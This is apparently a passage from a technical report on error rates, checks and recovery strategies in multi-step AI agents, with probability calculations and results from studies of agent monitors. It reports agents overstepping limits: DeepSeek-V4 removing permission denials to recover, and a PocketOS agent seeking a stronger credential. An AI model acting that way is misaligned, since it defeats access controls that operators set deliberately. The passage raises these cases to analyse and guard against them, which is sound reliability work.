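Small error rates matter because agents take many steps. Let e be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the chance that a check catches the error. A step then produces an uncaught error with probability e(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an uncaught error is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For an error rate of 2% per step, this gives:

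| Share of errors caught | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

An agent that has to notice wrong values itself is a poor substitute for a check that catches 90% of them. Kraishan's data suggest an estimate of 44% for the share of plausible wrong values that an agent recognises. If it corrects all of those, its chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected error is 57%. If the tool returns explicit errors instead, of which the agent recognises 88%, the chance rises to 89%. Making failures explicit therefore helps nearly as much as the 90% check, even though the tool fails just as often.

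Checks also stop valid calls. If a check falsely rejects 1% of them, a run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of meeting at least one false rejection:

1 − (1 − 0.98 × 0.01)⁵⁰ = 0.39

At a rate of 8%, the lower of the two possible figures for SPARC's model judges, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal in a long run is 98%, so almost every long run would need a way to continue after one.

The formula gives the chance that no error goes uncaught, which differs from the chance that the run succeeds. A run can succeed despite an uncaught error if no later step depends on it. It can also fail when every error is caught, if one of them can't be repaired.

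### When the steps are not independent

An average error rate can hide a common cause. Suppose a developer's template puts a style description in front of every image prompt. If the description is too long, every prompt loses text; otherwise, none does. If one run in 50 uses the overlong version, the average error rate per step is still 2%, but 98% of runs have no errors and the other 2% are wrong throughout. The formula assumes independent errors, so it would have predicted that only 36% of runs have no errors, with the same number of errors spread over nearly two thirds of the runs.

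The formula can still hold when errors lead to further errors, because it uses only the chance of an uncaught error at each step, given that none has occurred so far. What happens after the first error affects the amount of damage, which can be large when the first call is faulty. In Gurram's results, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0% in that case.

The catch rate depends on the mix of errors, so it can change even when the check stays the same. Suppose a check stops every error of form and no error of meaning. If nine errors in ten concern form, c is 90% and a run of 50 steps has a 90% chance of staying clean. If the developer switches to a model that makes as many errors overall but only half of them concern form, c drops to 50% and the chance of a clean run drops to 61%.

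Several agents that repeat one mistake can also look like independent confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and followed it through the system. In its model, each agent that repeats the statement gives the next agent another chance to adopt it. If the chance of adoption were 30% per message (an invented figure), it would rise to 66% after three messages (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). The three agents that sent them may all have copied the same source, so a majority vote among them would confirm the error.

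### Retry, repair, ask or stop

Once a check has failed, the right response depends on the cause:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong with a generation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Retry unchanged | The fault is temporary, such as a timeout | The same truncated prompt loses the same words again |
| Repair and retry | The cause is known and only one correction makes sense | The repair drops part of the request |
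| Ask the user | The missing fact or choice is the user's | Frequent questions teach the user to approve without reading |
| Stop and report | Nobody has permitted the action, or no valid source is left | A false rejection ends useful work |

Retrying works well for temporary faults. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry after a temporary fault had a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two retries would succeed 75% of the time. If the fault is permanent, retrying a generation tool can make it more likely that a wrong output is accepted. Suppose the prompt has lost its last condition, so that every new picture is wrong, and the checker mistakenly accepts 10% of wrong pictures. After five attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 41%, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. This chance rises with each attempt, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

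Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that advises the agent according to the type of fault. It recommends one or two retries after a timeout and none after a permission denial. After partial data, it recommends one retry and then treating the data as unavailable. Ordinary code also checks whether the values in the agent's draft answer appear in any tool result, and recalculates simple totals. If a check fails, the agent has to revise the answer once, but the answer is not blocked. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

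An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. Gurram's monitor withheld suspicious answers altogether. When a program scored the results against the tools' true outputs, the monitor did no better than withholding answers at random. A false rejection does little harm if it only makes the agent look again.

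The monitor by Kaynar and colleagues helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It started supervising only after an error, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Recalculating a total can't reveal missing rows either, if the total is correct for the rows that arrived. The tool would have to return the expected number of rows along with the data, so that code could compare it with the number received.

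Repair requires limits on what an agent may change. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The change counted as a recovery in this test, but on a live system the denial may be deliberate. An agent that removes it is acting like the PocketOS agent, which looked for a stronger credential. Shortening a prompt is less risky, but it can still drop a condition, so the checker should compare the new picture with the user's original request.

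Asking the user is the only reliable response when a fact is missing. *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent that assesses new connections to an electricity grid, uses code to request missing inputs from the user before the model starts work. Failure to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified. It is usually better to ask before generation than afterwards, when the user has already waited and paid for a picture.

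If ImageRSI's loop uses up its budget without an accepted picture, an orchestrator can still show the best one, provided the result lists the requirements that picture failed. For the poster, a user who is told "the lighthouse extends into the space for the title" can choose to crop the picture, move the title or pay for another attempt.
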